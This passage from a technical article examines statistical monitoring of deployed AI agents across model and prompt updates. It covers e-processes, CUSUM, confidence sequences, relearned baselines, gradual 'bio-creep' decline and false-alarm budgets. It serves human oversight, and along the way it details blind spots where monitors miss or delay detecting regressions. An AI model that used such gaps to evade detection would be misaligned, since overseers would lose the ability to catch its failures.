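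If the old version failed exactly 10% of the time, however, the second term vanishes and the formula gives about 27 tasks for any T. The exact logarithms give 67 tasks for a fresh test and 894 after 1,000 old tasks. The results differ because the proof replaces ln(1 + x) with x, which is accurate only for small bets, and the bet in the running example is large. It doubles the wealth after a failure and reduces it by 11% after a success. At a 10% failure rate, the expected wealth stays constant only because a few very lucky gamblers raise the average, while a typical gambler loses steadily. The bound correctly shows that the delay can grow in proportion to T, but it omits the part of the loss caused by betting heavily on an agent that only just meets the baseline.

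Smaller bets reduce the delay that old results add. With λ = 0.1 instead of 1.11, a fresh test takes about 326 tasks to detect the regression. Starting with 1,000 old tasks at a 10% failure rate raises this only to about 372, and starting with 5,000 raises it to about 560. An owner who cannot restart the test could divide the starting money equally between the two bets. By the same arithmetic, detection then takes about 83 tasks with no old results, 450 with 1,000 and 630 with 5,000. Dividing the money protects less well when the old version did better than the baseline. With 1,000 old tasks at a 5% failure rate, the divided test needs about 970 tasks.

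The adaptive bets in the experiments by Timans and colleagues avoid the deficit but introduce a different delay. The bet is zero while the average of earlier losses is at or below the baseline, so the test loses no wealth while the old version performs well. After the update, though, that average still includes the old results. If the old version failed 5% of 1,000 tasks, the average over all tasks reaches 10% only 500 tasks after the regression, and the bet is zero until then. The test needs roughly another 340 tasks to reach the threshold because its bets start very small. The total delay of about 840 tasks is less than half the delay with the constant bet but more than ten times that of a fresh test.

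If the owner resets the wealth to 1 at the update but keeps the old results in the average that sets the bets, much of the delay remains.

Timans and colleagues knew about this problem and let their monitors use only the most recent results. In the experiment where unfamiliar images became more common over time, they used the latest 50. The short delays they report for that experiment therefore don't apply to a test that keeps its whole history.

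### Running averages and confidence sequences

Many owners will watch a simpler statistic, the share of all tasks so far that failed. Suppose they set an alarm line at 13%. After 1,000 old tasks with 100 failures and n new tasks at a 20% failure rate, the expected share is (100 + 0.2n)/(1,000 + n), which passes 13% after about 429 new tasks. With 5,000 old tasks at the same 10% failure rate, it takes about 2,140. With 1,000 old tasks, lowering the line to 11% would cut the delay to about 111 new tasks, but the share would then have a standard error of almost one percentage point, so an unchanged agent would often cross that line.

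Rearranging the formula for the e-process with a constant bet shows that it also tracks a running average. It reaches 20 exactly when the share of failures after t tasks reaches 14.5% + 3.7/t. Because this threshold is higher than 13%, 1,000 old tasks delay the e-process longer than they delay the average with a 13% threshold. However, the 13% threshold has no comparable guarantee against false alarms, and the average will often cross it by chance in the first few dozen tasks.

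A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however often one looks. An owner could compute one for the average failure rate over all tasks and raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above 10%. Suppose the lower end of each interval is three standard errors below the average, roughly what a well-tuned 95% sequence achieves. If the old version failed exactly 10% of the time, the delay is about 80 tasks with no old results, 330 with 1,000 and 680 with 5,000. It grows with the square root of the number of old tasks, because more data also narrow the interval. If the old version failed 5% of the time, the delay again grows in direct proportion to the number of old tasks, because the new failures must first bring the average up to 10%. With 1,000 old tasks, the delay is then about 890 tasks.

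The intervals remain correct because they estimate the average failure rate over both versions, which stays low for a long time. The owner, however, wants to know the new version's failure rate. Timans and colleagues draw the same distinction between an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which monitors the average risk since the start, and their own test, whose null hypothesis concerns the risk at every step. But the product used to test that hypothesis still includes old results.

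### Sliding windows

A sliding window keeps only the latest W results, so the old version's results stop affecting the alarm after W new tasks. With W = 1,000 and an alarm threshold of 13%, the average crosses the threshold about 300 tasks after the regression, whether the old version had handled 1,000 tasks or 100,000.

During those 1,000 tasks, the window contains results from both versions. A shorter window drops the old version's results sooner. With W = 200, the expected average passes 13% after 60 tasks, but its standard error at a 10% failure rate is 2.1 percentage points, so a healthy agent's average will often cross that threshold too. Timans and colleagues describe the same trade-off. In their test on data from a naval gas turbine, the plain average raised more false alarms with shorter windows.

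Using only recent results to choose the next bet does not affect the guarantee, because the bet is still fixed before the outcome is known. But if the test multiplies only the latest W betting factors, Ville's inequality does not bound the chance that one of these products will eventually exceed 20 under the null hypothesis. Each product still has an expected value of at most 1, but every new task creates another product with another chance to exceed 20.

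### A reference pool that absorbs the regression

An owner without an agreed baseline can compare each new result with a pool of earlier ones. Conformal test martingales, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk introduced, do this by ranking each new score among all scores so far. As long as nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The detector bets that new scores will rank unusually high. After an update, the pool also takes in the new version's results, so bad results gradually stop ranking as unusual.

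When new results are added to the pool they are compared against, a long record of the old version helps. If the pool holds 100 old results with 10% failures, adding 100 new tasks with 20% failures raises its failure rate to 15%, which halves the difference between the pool and the new version. Even a test given the new failure rate would gain an expected total of only 0.0367 in log-evidence for each old result in the pool, however long the regression lasted. With fewer than about 82 old results, the expected log-evidence never reaches ln 20. With 1,000, the new results have little effect, since the pool's failure rate is still only 10.9% after 100 new tasks. An owner can avoid the problem by closing the pool at the update.

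*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) compared detectors in simulations at the same rate of false alarms. The rank-based detectors had average delays comparable to those of detectors with imprecise information about the change, and not much longer than those of optimal detectors with full information. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the delay of the standard methods can grow with the square root of the average run length, while the delay of new versions with learned scores grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An owner who wants false alarms to be 100 times rarer may therefore have to accept a delay ten times as long with the standard methods, but only about 104 more tasks with the new versions in the running example. The proofs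 assume independent observations. They describe long-run growth, so the simulated delays do not contradict them.

A model that continually corrects itself can remove the signal in a similar way. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three forecasting models on five public data streams of transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. The researchers added a component that corrects each model's forecasts using recent errors, then permanently shifted the true values at a known point. On four of the five streams, the corrected forecasts' error scores rose and fell again within about 100 steps, the length of one forecast, while the uncorrected model's scores remained 14 to 17 times their earlier level for at least 2,000 steps. Within 960 steps, an e-detector with a threshold of 400 raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the uncorrected errors and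 in none on the corrected ones. Outside the weather data, the correction had reduced the errors after the shift, so the lack of alarms about current performance was partly justified. But a monitor that used only the corrected errors would have missed the change in conditions.

### Detectors that cannot fall behind

Industrial statisticians have long called this problem inertia. In *The Inertial Properties of Quality Control Charts* (2005), William Woodall and Mahmoud Mahmoud proposed measuring it by "signal resistance", the largest deviation from target that does not trigger an immediate signal. They supported adding a limit on individual measurements to charts of exponentially weighted averages, which give older results progressively less weight. Such a limit catches a sudden large change even when past data keep the average within its own limits.

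A single success or failure cannot be extreme, so a comparable measure for an agent is how many consecutive failures it takes to raise the alarm. In the next table, the old version failed 100 of its 1,000 tasks, and the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts thresholds come from the earlier comparison of detectors.

| Detector | Alarm threshold | Failures in a row from a fresh start | Failures in a row after 1,000 old tasks |
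|---|---|---|---|
| Plain e-process | 20 | 5 | 58 |
| CUSUM | 70 | 7 | at most 7 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 2,500 | 11 | at most 11 |

The CUSUM never falls below zero, so good results cannot build up a deficit that later failures must first erase. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is similarly protected because it settles at 8 in an unbroken series of successes, since (1 + 8) × 8/9 = 8. As long as the bets are constant, evidence carried over from the old version cannot make either detector raise the alarm later than it would after a fresh start. If the bets adapt to the average of all past results, a CUSUM's alarm would still be delayed while the old version's influence on that average fades.

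The weighted detector described earlier avoids the deficit and has the same guarantee on false alarms as the plain e-process. It detects a regression at task 10,000 roughly 480 tasks after it begins, while the plain e-process takes about 8,300.

Resetting a CUSUM to zero at an update can even slow detection. While the agent fails 10% of its tasks, the CUSUM is often slightly above zero by chance, and a reset discards that value. In the running example, this adds about 9 tasks to the average delay if the new version has regressed. If the CUSUM were at 2.54, as it was after the ten invented results above, a reset would add about 37 tasks.

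If the old version was healthy, that positive value arose by chance, and keeping it through a harmless update brings the next false alarm closer. But the problem may have started before the recorded update, in which case the value may be evidence worth keeping. Anthropic's routing error was already 24 days old when the load-balancing change made it much worse, and a monitor that restarted at that change would have discarded any evidence collected until then.

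### Evidence from loan and forecasting models

Evidence from earlier months appears to have delayed an alarm in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), which monitored models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will pay off their loans early. One model was retrained every January, and another was left unchanged from 2015. From January 2016 to August 2025, a test that multiplied together all the monthly evidence since the start never reached its threshold of 20 for either model. A statistic that starts a new test every month and adds together the evidence from all of them first crossed 20 in January 2018 for both models, and was above 20 in about 70 of the 116 months.

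However, the product tests whether the calibration slope has fallen below 0.646, while the restarted sum tests whether the overall level of early repayment has moved outside a tolerance. The slope describes how strongly the model's scores separate loans that are paid off early from the rest. A refinancing wave can change the level of early repayment without affecting the slope. At the end of the period, the estimated slopes were 0.907 for the retrained model, using data since 2004, and 0.760 for the frozen one. Both are above 0.646, so the product may have raised no alarm because there was no such drop to detect.

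Xu also used a rule that starts a new confidence sequence for the slope every month and raises an alarm when the sequences have no value in common. This rule signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018. A slope can fall and stay above 0.646, so this alarm does not show that the product was late.

The study by Han and colleagues lets us check the size of the deficit more closely. Their monitor ranks each forecast error among earlier ones and converts the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, which is small when the error is unusually large. It then multiplies its wealth by εp^(ε−1), where ε sets the betting rule. If all values of p are equally likely, the log-wealth changes by an average of ln ε + 1 − ε per forecast error, which is a loss of 1.40 for ε = 0.1 and 0.0054 for ε = 0.9.

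Han and colleagues found that 60% of the way through each run, the log-wealth for ε = 0.1 was between 10,642 and 43,491 below the alarm threshold of ln 20. The formula predicts deficits of roughly 10,900 to 43,900 for runs of those lengths, so the observed deficits are very close to what healthy scores should produce. No single score could add much more than 7 to the log-wealth, so even 960 extreme errors in a row would not have closed the smallest deficit.

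The rule with ε = 0.1 had also appeared to control false alarms best. It crossed the threshold in only 5 of 90 runs on unaltered data, close to the 4.5 that a 5% false-alarm rate allows. The rule with ε = 0.9 crossed in all 90, but this does not show that it is sensitive to real changes. Successive forecasts overlapped, so their errors were strongly dependent and the false-alarm guarantee did not apply. The formula implies that on data of the same length that met the guarantee's assumptions, the rule with ε = 0.9 would also fall behind, by about 40 to 170 log units. Han and colleagues did not measure how well either rule detects a change.

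They compared a product that never restarts with a restarting e-detector after the permanent shift. Both statistics used the same errors from the uncorrected models, taken from every 96th forecast to avoid overlap. The table shows results for the smaller of two shifts. The last column shows the number of alarms in the matching runs without a shift.

| Statistic | Alarms within 480 steps | Alarms within 960 steps | Alarms within 960 steps without a shift |
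|---|---|---|---|
| Product without restart, threshold 20 | 3 of 45 | 19 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| E-detector, threshold 20 | 35 of 45 | 39 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| E-detector, threshold 400 | 27 of 45 | 28 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The e-detector detected the shift much faster than the product, even at a threshold of 400, where it raised no alarms in the matching unshifted runs during this period. The product was a weighted average over 19 values of ε, up to 0.95. Averaging limits the deficit, so a product that used a single large ε would probably have done worse.

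The comparison still exaggerates the advantage of restarting. On unaltered data, the product crossed its threshold at some point in 26 of the 45 runs, and a product already above its threshold when the shift came could not raise a new alarm. Neither statistic had a valid guarantee on these dependent errors. The 45 runs also provide less information than 45 independent runs would, because they combine five data streams with three models and three random seeds. All 27 early alarms at the threshold of 400 came from three of the streams, where every run raised one.

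## Deciding what counts as a new system, and what to keep from the old one

Restarting the statistic at an update detects a regression sooner, but that alone does not justify discarding the old data. The owner also has to decide whether the old results are evidence about the new version, and which other parts of the monitor may no longer be valid after the update.

### Which system the results describe

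The null hypothesis in the running example is that the version now in service fails at most 10% of the time. Suppose the owner knows when the update took place and wants to compare the hypothesis that the new version fails 10% of the time with the hypothesis that it fails 20% of the time. The two hypotheses differ only about the new version, so they assign the same probability to every result of the old one. Each old result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should add nothing to the log-evidence. But a statistic that has run since the old version's first task subtracts 0.118 for each old success, as if the new version had produced it.

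*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a law firm tests a research assistant on 200 requests of one kind, reviews the memos, and finds one defective. The upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%, so the firm has good evidence for using the tested configuration on such requests. The firm's test gives no estimate of the defect rate with a later model build or a later index of the legal database, because nobody has sampled memos from those configurations.

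Successive versions usually resemble each other, and most updates do no harm, so a new version is more likely to be good if the old one was. The owner can therefore reasonably use the old results to form expectations about a new version, but not as a substitute for results from the new version. The owner can learn how much updates tend to change performance only from a series of updates. Ten thousand tasks under one version measure that version's performance precisely but give no information about how much the next update will change it.

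### Reliability earned by a predecessor

The same mistake can also keep a bad version certified. Suppose the owner tests in the opposite direction, to certify that the agent fails less than 20% of the time. Each success now multiplies the evidence by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each failure halves it. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks gains 0.0367 in log-evidence per task on average and reaches a threshold of 20 after about 82 tasks. After 1,000 tasks its log-evidence is about 37. If an update then raises the failure rate to 20%, the log-evidence falls by only 0.0444 per task on average. It stays above the threshold for roughly another 760 tasks, about 150 of them failures, so the new version remains certified on the old version's evidence even though its failure rate is no longer below 20%.

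*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in agent memories, which are stored answers that let an agent skip steps of reasoning. A stored answer becomes wrong when the facts behind it change. Existing systems often decide whether to trust it by counting votes for and against. In one run, a stored answer was certified after 33 checked results, and an edit to the facts then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%. A CUSUM with likelihood-ratio weights raised an alarm at the fourth check. Counters modelled on two existing systems had not withdrawn the answer by the end of the run and had let through 2,427 outdated answers, compared with 29 under the CUSUM.

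Zhou and colleagues recommend restarting the certificate whenever either the stored answers or the live reasoning they replace changes. Their experiments concern memories, not model updates, but credit accumulates in the same way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings respond to actions, similarly notes that a model can adapt successfully but no longer be safe after the update.

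### What to keep, part by part

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes changes to the model and harness, changes in how people use the system, and changes in whatever decides which answers are correct. Each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. An update changes only the model or harness, so it gives no immediate reason to discard the tasks or the judge.

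At an update, the owner should restart a plain e-process and any average of earlier results used to set its bets. A CUSUM carries no deficit from the old version, so the owner can keep it running and start a second one at zero. When an alarm comes, the second CUSUM shows how much of the evidence came from the new version. If it is still near zero, the problem probably began before the update.

The accepted failure rate is set by what customers can tolerate, which a model update doesn't change. Other baselines describe how an agent behaves, and these can lose their meaning after an update. For example, part of the drift score in Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measures how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from the mix in a reference session. A new model that reads more files before editing could move far from that reference and still fail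 less often.

Whether the owner can keep the old alarm threshold depends on how it was set. The general threshold of 2,500 for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic carries over to any new version. The owner has to recheck the fitted CUSUM threshold of 70 if the new version's failures might come in runs. A threshold calibrated on a sample of past behaviour also depends on the sample's size. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a calibration with mismatched sample sizes flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier.

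A fixed set of evaluation tasks is worth keeping because it tests the old and new versions on the same work. But a developer who tests one modification after another on the same data can gradually fit the agent to that data. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes two existing protections, reporting results only on a coarse grid and correcting for the number of modifications tried. The paper's own procedures also account for the similarity between successive modifications. In the paper's analyses, these procedures controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved a substantially larger number of beneficial modifications than the earlier methods.

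The judge, including its model version, should stay the same, because a change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. If the judge must change too, the owner should make the two changes at different times.

Only the record of past updates becomes more useful with every update. Suppose 2 of the last 20 updates were regressions like the one in the running example. Before any new results, the odds of a regression are 1 to 9. When the e-process reaches 20, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If only 1 update in 100 had been a regression, the same evidence would give 17%. Calculating the regression rate requires a record of the harmless updates too, and a rate based on one or two regressions is very rough.

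### How a regression becomes the norm

The most damaging mistake is to relearn the baseline from the new version's first results. Suppose the new version fails 20 of its first 100 tasks and the owner sets the baseline to 20%. The regressed agent now satisfies the null hypothesis, so Ville's inequality, which normally limits false alarms, limits the chance of ever detecting the regression to 5%. If someone later repairs the agent, its restored performance will look unusually good against the new baseline.

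Relearning the baseline can also cause false alarms after a harmless update. With 100 results and a true failure rate of 10%, the estimated baseline has a standard error of three percentage points. About one time in five, the agent will fail seven or fewer of those tasks, which puts the baseline at 7% or lower. A test against a 7% baseline with well-chosen bets would then raise an alarm about an unchanged agent after roughly 490 tasks.

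Adopting the new version's behaviour as the baseline is most tempting when the monitor's baseline describes behaviour and the new version behaves differently. Narayanan and Nagaraj track the agent's written reasoning by turning each chain of reasoning into a vector and comparing recent vectors with the average from a set of validation runs. They warn against accepting whatever average those runs produce. The validation tasks must cover the agent's real work, the runs must be reasonably consistent, and the riskiest agents need at least 500 runs. People must also review at least 10% of the runs and mark the reasoning as acceptable. This review matters most here because its standard doesn't come from the new version.

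For failure rates, the equivalent precaution is to let new results lower the baseline but never raise it. An owner whose agent has reliably failed only 4% of its tasks can hold later versions to a stricter limit than 10%. Raising the limit should be an explicit decision, recorded with the name of the person who made it.

### Decline in small steps

A fixed comparison can also fail if its reference moves with every update. Suppose the owner accepts any update that adds at most two percentage points to the failure rate of the version it replaces. If the agent starts with a 10% failure rate and ten updates in a row each add one point, the rate reaches 20% even though every update passes the comparison. This can happen even if the owner measures each rate exactly.

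Statisticians who study drug trials call this "bio-creep". Regulators may accept a new drug if it is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin, and the standard can fall over a series of trials if each uses the latest accepted drug as its reference. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined the same risk for medical software by simulating updates to a classifier. They allowed a margin of five percentage points on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. Both measures declined steadily under a policy that tested each update against the last approved version. Policies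 that required an update to be acceptable against every previously approved version controlled the decline.

Testing only against the first version would not have been a good substitute. In another simulation, where the proposed updates first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, comparison with the first version did about as badly as approving every update, because it allowed the software to lose all its earlier improvements. An agent that has improved from 10% failures to 4% could likewise return to 10% in one update and pass. Comparison with the last approved version gave the best average performance in that simulation, so the stricter policies reduce average performance when most updates are honest attempts at improvement.

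Each small increase is also much harder to detect than the total increase. A one-sided test at the 5% level with 500 tasks per version would detect the rise from 10% to 11% only about 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 11,600 tasks per version, whereas detecting the difference between the original and the tenth update takes about 155. If the owner had compared each update with the original version and kept the same two-point tolerance, the third update would have failed.

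Restarting the monitor at every update makes small regressions harder to detect. At a failure rate of 13%, even the best-suited bets need about 650 tasks to multiply the evidence by 20, so a statistic that restarts every 300 tasks will seldom get that far. A CUSUM designed for small regressions and carried across updates can keep accumulating evidence that the agent's failure rate has been above 10% for several versions. It is therefore worth running alongside the restarted statistic, which tests only the current version.

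These remedies assume the agent's tasks stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier procedures for controlling errors over many approvals require independent data from one unchanging distribution. If customers bring harder tasks each year, the old version's recorded failure rate is no longer a fair baseline for the new one. The owner would have to run the old version on current tasks, which is possible only while its developer still offers it.

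### How much an update should void

Narayanan and Nagaraj take the strictest position. When the underlying model's developer releases a new version, the institution suspends the agent, discards the behavioural baseline, clears the stored recent results and recomputes the alarm threshold. The agent returns to service only after passing a full validation. They allow no exceptions for the two higher risk tiers and treat an edit to the system prompt as a model change. This makes sense for their monitor because a new model can change the form of the written reasoning so much that distances from the old average become meaningless. A limit on the failure rate doesn't have that weakness, so their argument isn't a reason to discard it. Their simulation used artificial vectors and injected drift, and didn't test a change of model.

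The model of Zhou and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the share of tasks a certified version would handle if every update required full revalidation. If certification takes n tasks and updates arrive at random, on average every m tasks, that share is about e^(−n/m). With the 82 tasks calculated earlier, it is 92% for an update every 1,000 tasks but only 44% for one every 100. An agent whose servers or prompts change several times a day would hardly ever be certified.

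Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a more selective rule. Each deployed agent has a profile stating how independently it may act, in what field, with which actions and under which controls. The profile also lists the changes that void it. They want the system to separate these from changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect. A new field of use, the removal of a critical control, or a model or harness change that can alter tested behaviour would ordinarily void the profile. Someone therefore has to judge what a change can alter before seeing its results. They also mention the opposite default, in which a profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it on fresh evidence. This would limit the damage from a change that nobody noticed.

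Reynolds divides the assurance more finely, into separate claims about the tested system, its tasks, its operating conditions, the outcomes and the period. An update requires rechecking only the claims whose assumptions it affects. Task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures can often be kept, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change. If the model's provider neither lets the owner freeze a version nor explains what changed, Reynolds would narrow the permitted use.

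Partial invalidation requires less testing, but it fails when someone misjudges what a change affects. Full suspension avoids that judgment but depends entirely on the quality of the validation.

### Limits declared before the update

Developers can also preserve old evidence by stating in advance what the update may change. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), the developer commits to a region of inputs before training, such as medical questions. The paper then measures leakage, the share of inputs outside that region on which the new and old models decide differently. This requires both models' decisions on the same inputs, but not the correct answers. If the models agreed on every input tested outside the region, the paper's formula would certify leakage below 5% after 158 inputs, with a 5% risk of error.

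Ordinary updates did badly on this measure in Usama and Qadir's tests, which mainly used multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. When they adapted models to a field or a policy with a common lightweight training method, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by only 1.1 percentage points, so an owner who looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that little had happened there, but 9.9% of the decisions had changed and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong. Training the new model to preserve the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts brought leakage low enough to certify in many cases, usually with a few hundred to a few thousand inputs.

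The method doesn't yet suit most agents. On open-ended chat, grouping the requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, and no update could be certified. A certificate also doesn't show whether the changes inside the declared region are good. Small allowances add up here too, since ten updates certified at 5% each could together change up to half of all decisions outside the declared regions.

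The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between planned and unplanned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Usama and Qadir note that the Act exempts changes through continued learning if the provider determined them in advance in the first assessment.

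The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers state in advance which changes they plan and how they will keep the device safe and effective. Feng, Emerson and Simon wrote their paper because the proposal didn't specify what such a procedure should look like. The FDA now lets manufacturers set out future modifications in a predetermined change control plan. In American banking, guidance issued in April 2026 leaves agents outside the scope of model risk management, according to Hsu and colleagues.

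These rules determine when a change needs a new review. A planned change can still cause a regression, so a monitor should treat it as a new version regardless of its legal status.

### Reusing old runs by reweighting

Old runs can sometimes predict how a new version will perform. If the owner knows how probable each recorded run was under both versions, the new failure rate can be estimated as

(1/n) Σ w_i x_i, with w_i = P_new(run i)/P_old(run i),

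where x_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Runs that the new version would produce more often count for more.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent for which part of this calculation is exact. The underlying model is frozen, and before each task the agent draws one of several strategy instructions with known probabilities. The system stores its runs, and two of its algorithms reuse them after the agent has changed. Suppose such an agent chooses between two instructions equally often and fails 6% of tasks with one and 14% with the other, or 10% overall. An update then makes it choose the worse instruction 80% of the time. Weighting the old runs by 0.4 for the better instruction and 1.6 for the worse one correctly predicts the new failure rate of 12.4%, and 1,000 old runs are equivalent to about 735 runs of the new version.

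This advantage disappears over longer runs because the weights multiply. If the two versions differed by the same amount in each of 20 independent choices, 1,000 old runs would give about as much information as two new ones. Old runs also contain no information about actions that the old version never took or about a new fault in the tools. Sengupta treats every structural edit to the harness as a new version and estimates its effect from results in deployment. He reports improvements of four and five more solved tasks out of 52, but these come from single runs of a whole set of mechanisms, so they don't measure how accurate the reuse of old runs is.

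### Three updates as test cases

The table applies each approach to a new model, a one-line prompt edit and a lower default for reasoning effort.

| Approach | New model | One-line prompt edit | Lower default effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension (Narayanan and Nagaraj) | Suspend and revalidate | Suspend and revalidate | Easily missed, because the inventory doesn't list this setting |
| Lapsing profile (Hsu and colleagues) | Profile lapses | Lapses if someone judges that the edit can alter tested behaviour | Same judgment, with a stronger case for lapsing |
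| Reopened claims (Reynolds) | Test the outputs again, keep tasks and scoring | Test the outputs again, including those the edit wasn't meant to affect | Test the outputs again at the new setting |
| Declared limits (Usama and Qadir) | Useful only if the new model targets a small share of inputs | Little use, since the line applies to every input | Little use, for the same reason |
| Reweighted runs (Sengupta) | Old runs are worth almost nothing | Weights become extreme in long runs | Possible if earlier runs used the lower setting |

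Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers shows how hard it is to classify a prompt edit. A reviewer could easily have classed the limit as having no effect, because a line about length doesn't look as if it would affect the quality of code. Full suspension might not have helped either, since Anthropic's own tests before release missed the loss in quality. Under either rule, the next chance to detect the loss would have been a fresh statistic on results from the deployed agent.

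The change of default effort raises a different problem, because Anthropic knew about a small loss and accepted it. An owner in this position should write down the new accepted failure rate before the change takes effect. If some users had already chosen the lower setting, their runs would give an early estimate of that rate. But those users may have had easier tasks, so the owner would need to compare the settings within each type of task.

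## Setting the false-alarm budget when the test restarts at every update

Restarting the statistic at each update helps it detect a bad update quickly, because it carries no deficit from the old version. But each reset is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the owner updates the agent every two weeks, restarts the plain e-process each time and keeps the alarm threshold at 20. If all 26 updates in a year are harmless, each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm in the year can reach 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Dependence between the tests cannot raise this maximum, because Ville's inequality holds from every reset, whatever happened under earlier versions.

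The true false-alarm probability in the running example is a little lower. The evidence doubles at each failure, so it usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, and a test that runs long enough has about a 3.9% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 26 updates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

The same arithmetic applies to checks before release. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies agents that analyse data and decide, for instance, whether two drug products are equivalent. Developers keep revising such agents, and a revision can make them reach wrong conclusions more often. If a check lets each bad version through with probability η, at least one of G bad versions gets through with probability 1 − (1 − η)^G, which approaches 1 as G grows.

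A 74% risk corresponds to an average of at most 1.3 false alarms a year. Even without correction, resetting the test at every update guarantees an average of at most one false alarm per 20 updates. That may be enough for an owner who can investigate an alarm in an hour, but an owner whose monitor automatically withdraws the new version probably wants a stricter guarantee.

### Dividing a fixed budget among the updates

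The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 26 tests, so each gets 0.19% and its threshold rises from 20 to 520. The chance of any false alarm in the year is at most the sum of these risks, or 5%. The expected delay after a bad update grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so to first order it only doubles, from 67 tasks to ln 520/0.0444, or about 141.

An equal split requires the owner to know the number of updates beforehand. After the 26th update, no budget remains. The owner could start a new budget each January, which would bound the false-alarm risk for each year but not for the agent's whole life.

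A spending series covers any number of updates. It gives the k-th test the level

α_k = 6α/(π²k²).

Because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, these levels add up to α. With α = 5%, the first update gets a level of 3.0% and a threshold of 33, for a delay of about 79 tasks. The 26th gets 0.0045% and a threshold of about 22,200, for a delay of about 225 tasks. The series gives a shorter delay than the equal split only at the first three updates, and its average delay over all 26 is about 185 tasks. Each tenfold increase in the number of past updates adds about 104 tasks to the delay.

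Sun and colleagues use this series in a setting where the growing strictness requires little extra data. Before each release, they simulate new datasets for which the correct conclusion is known, run the proposed version on them and compute an upper bound on its error rate. The number of datasets they need grows only with the logarithm of the update's number, and they can simulate more whenever the bound is too loose. In two examples, a language model proposed ten successive updates and the target error rate was 5%. Error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this validation and at most 4.5% and 4.4% with it. The validated agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

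The owner of a deployed agent has to wait for customers' tasks instead. In the running example, a delay of 225 tasks means about 22 extra failures, compared with 8 at the first update. Sun and colleagues bound the chance of ever releasing a version whose error rate is too high, because such a release could spoil every later decision. A false alarm about a healthy agent requires an investigation but has no lasting effect. A lifetime limit on the chance of error therefore suits approval better than monitoring.

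An owner who monitors several agents at once needs a false-alarm budget that covers all the tests together. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for ranking language models on a fixed benchmark. This budget limits the chance of ever reporting a false advantage, across all pairs of models and all repeated runs of the benchmark.

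In alpha-investing, each test uses part of a budget of permitted error, and each rejection of the null hypothesis adds to that budget. The two policies with error guarantees that Feng and colleagues tested for medical software combine this method with others, and they did not much reduce the approval of good updates. A monitor could similarly replenish its budget after each alarm. This would control roughly the share of alarms that are false, which is different from what the 5% limit controls. It would help least when nearly all updates are harmless, because there would be few alarms to replenish the budget.

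Lowering the thresholds is harder to justify. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a threshold below 1/α is safe if the evidence has a smooth enough distribution under the null hypothesis. With the paper's smoothness constant set to 1, a single test at the 5% level could use a threshold of 11.3 instead of 20. But evidence computed from successes and failures takes only discrete values, so it doesn't meet the smoothness condition. Even if it did, the lower threshold would save only about 13 tasks in the running example.

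### Limiting how often false alarms happen

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic needs no correction for resets. While the agent is healthy, the statistic's expected value grows by at most 1 per task, which guarantees a minimum average run length. Resetting the statistic to zero can only lower it, so with a threshold of 10,000 the average run length stays at or above 10,000 tasks, however many updates there are.

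The next table compares the remedies. The first delay column is the threshold's logarithm divided by 0.0444. The second column also accounts for how far the last failure pushes the evidence past the threshold. For the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, it also includes the evidence from tests that start after the update.

| Remedy | Threshold | First-order delay | Closer estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
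| No correction | 20 | 67 | 73 | On average, at most one false alarm in 20 updates |
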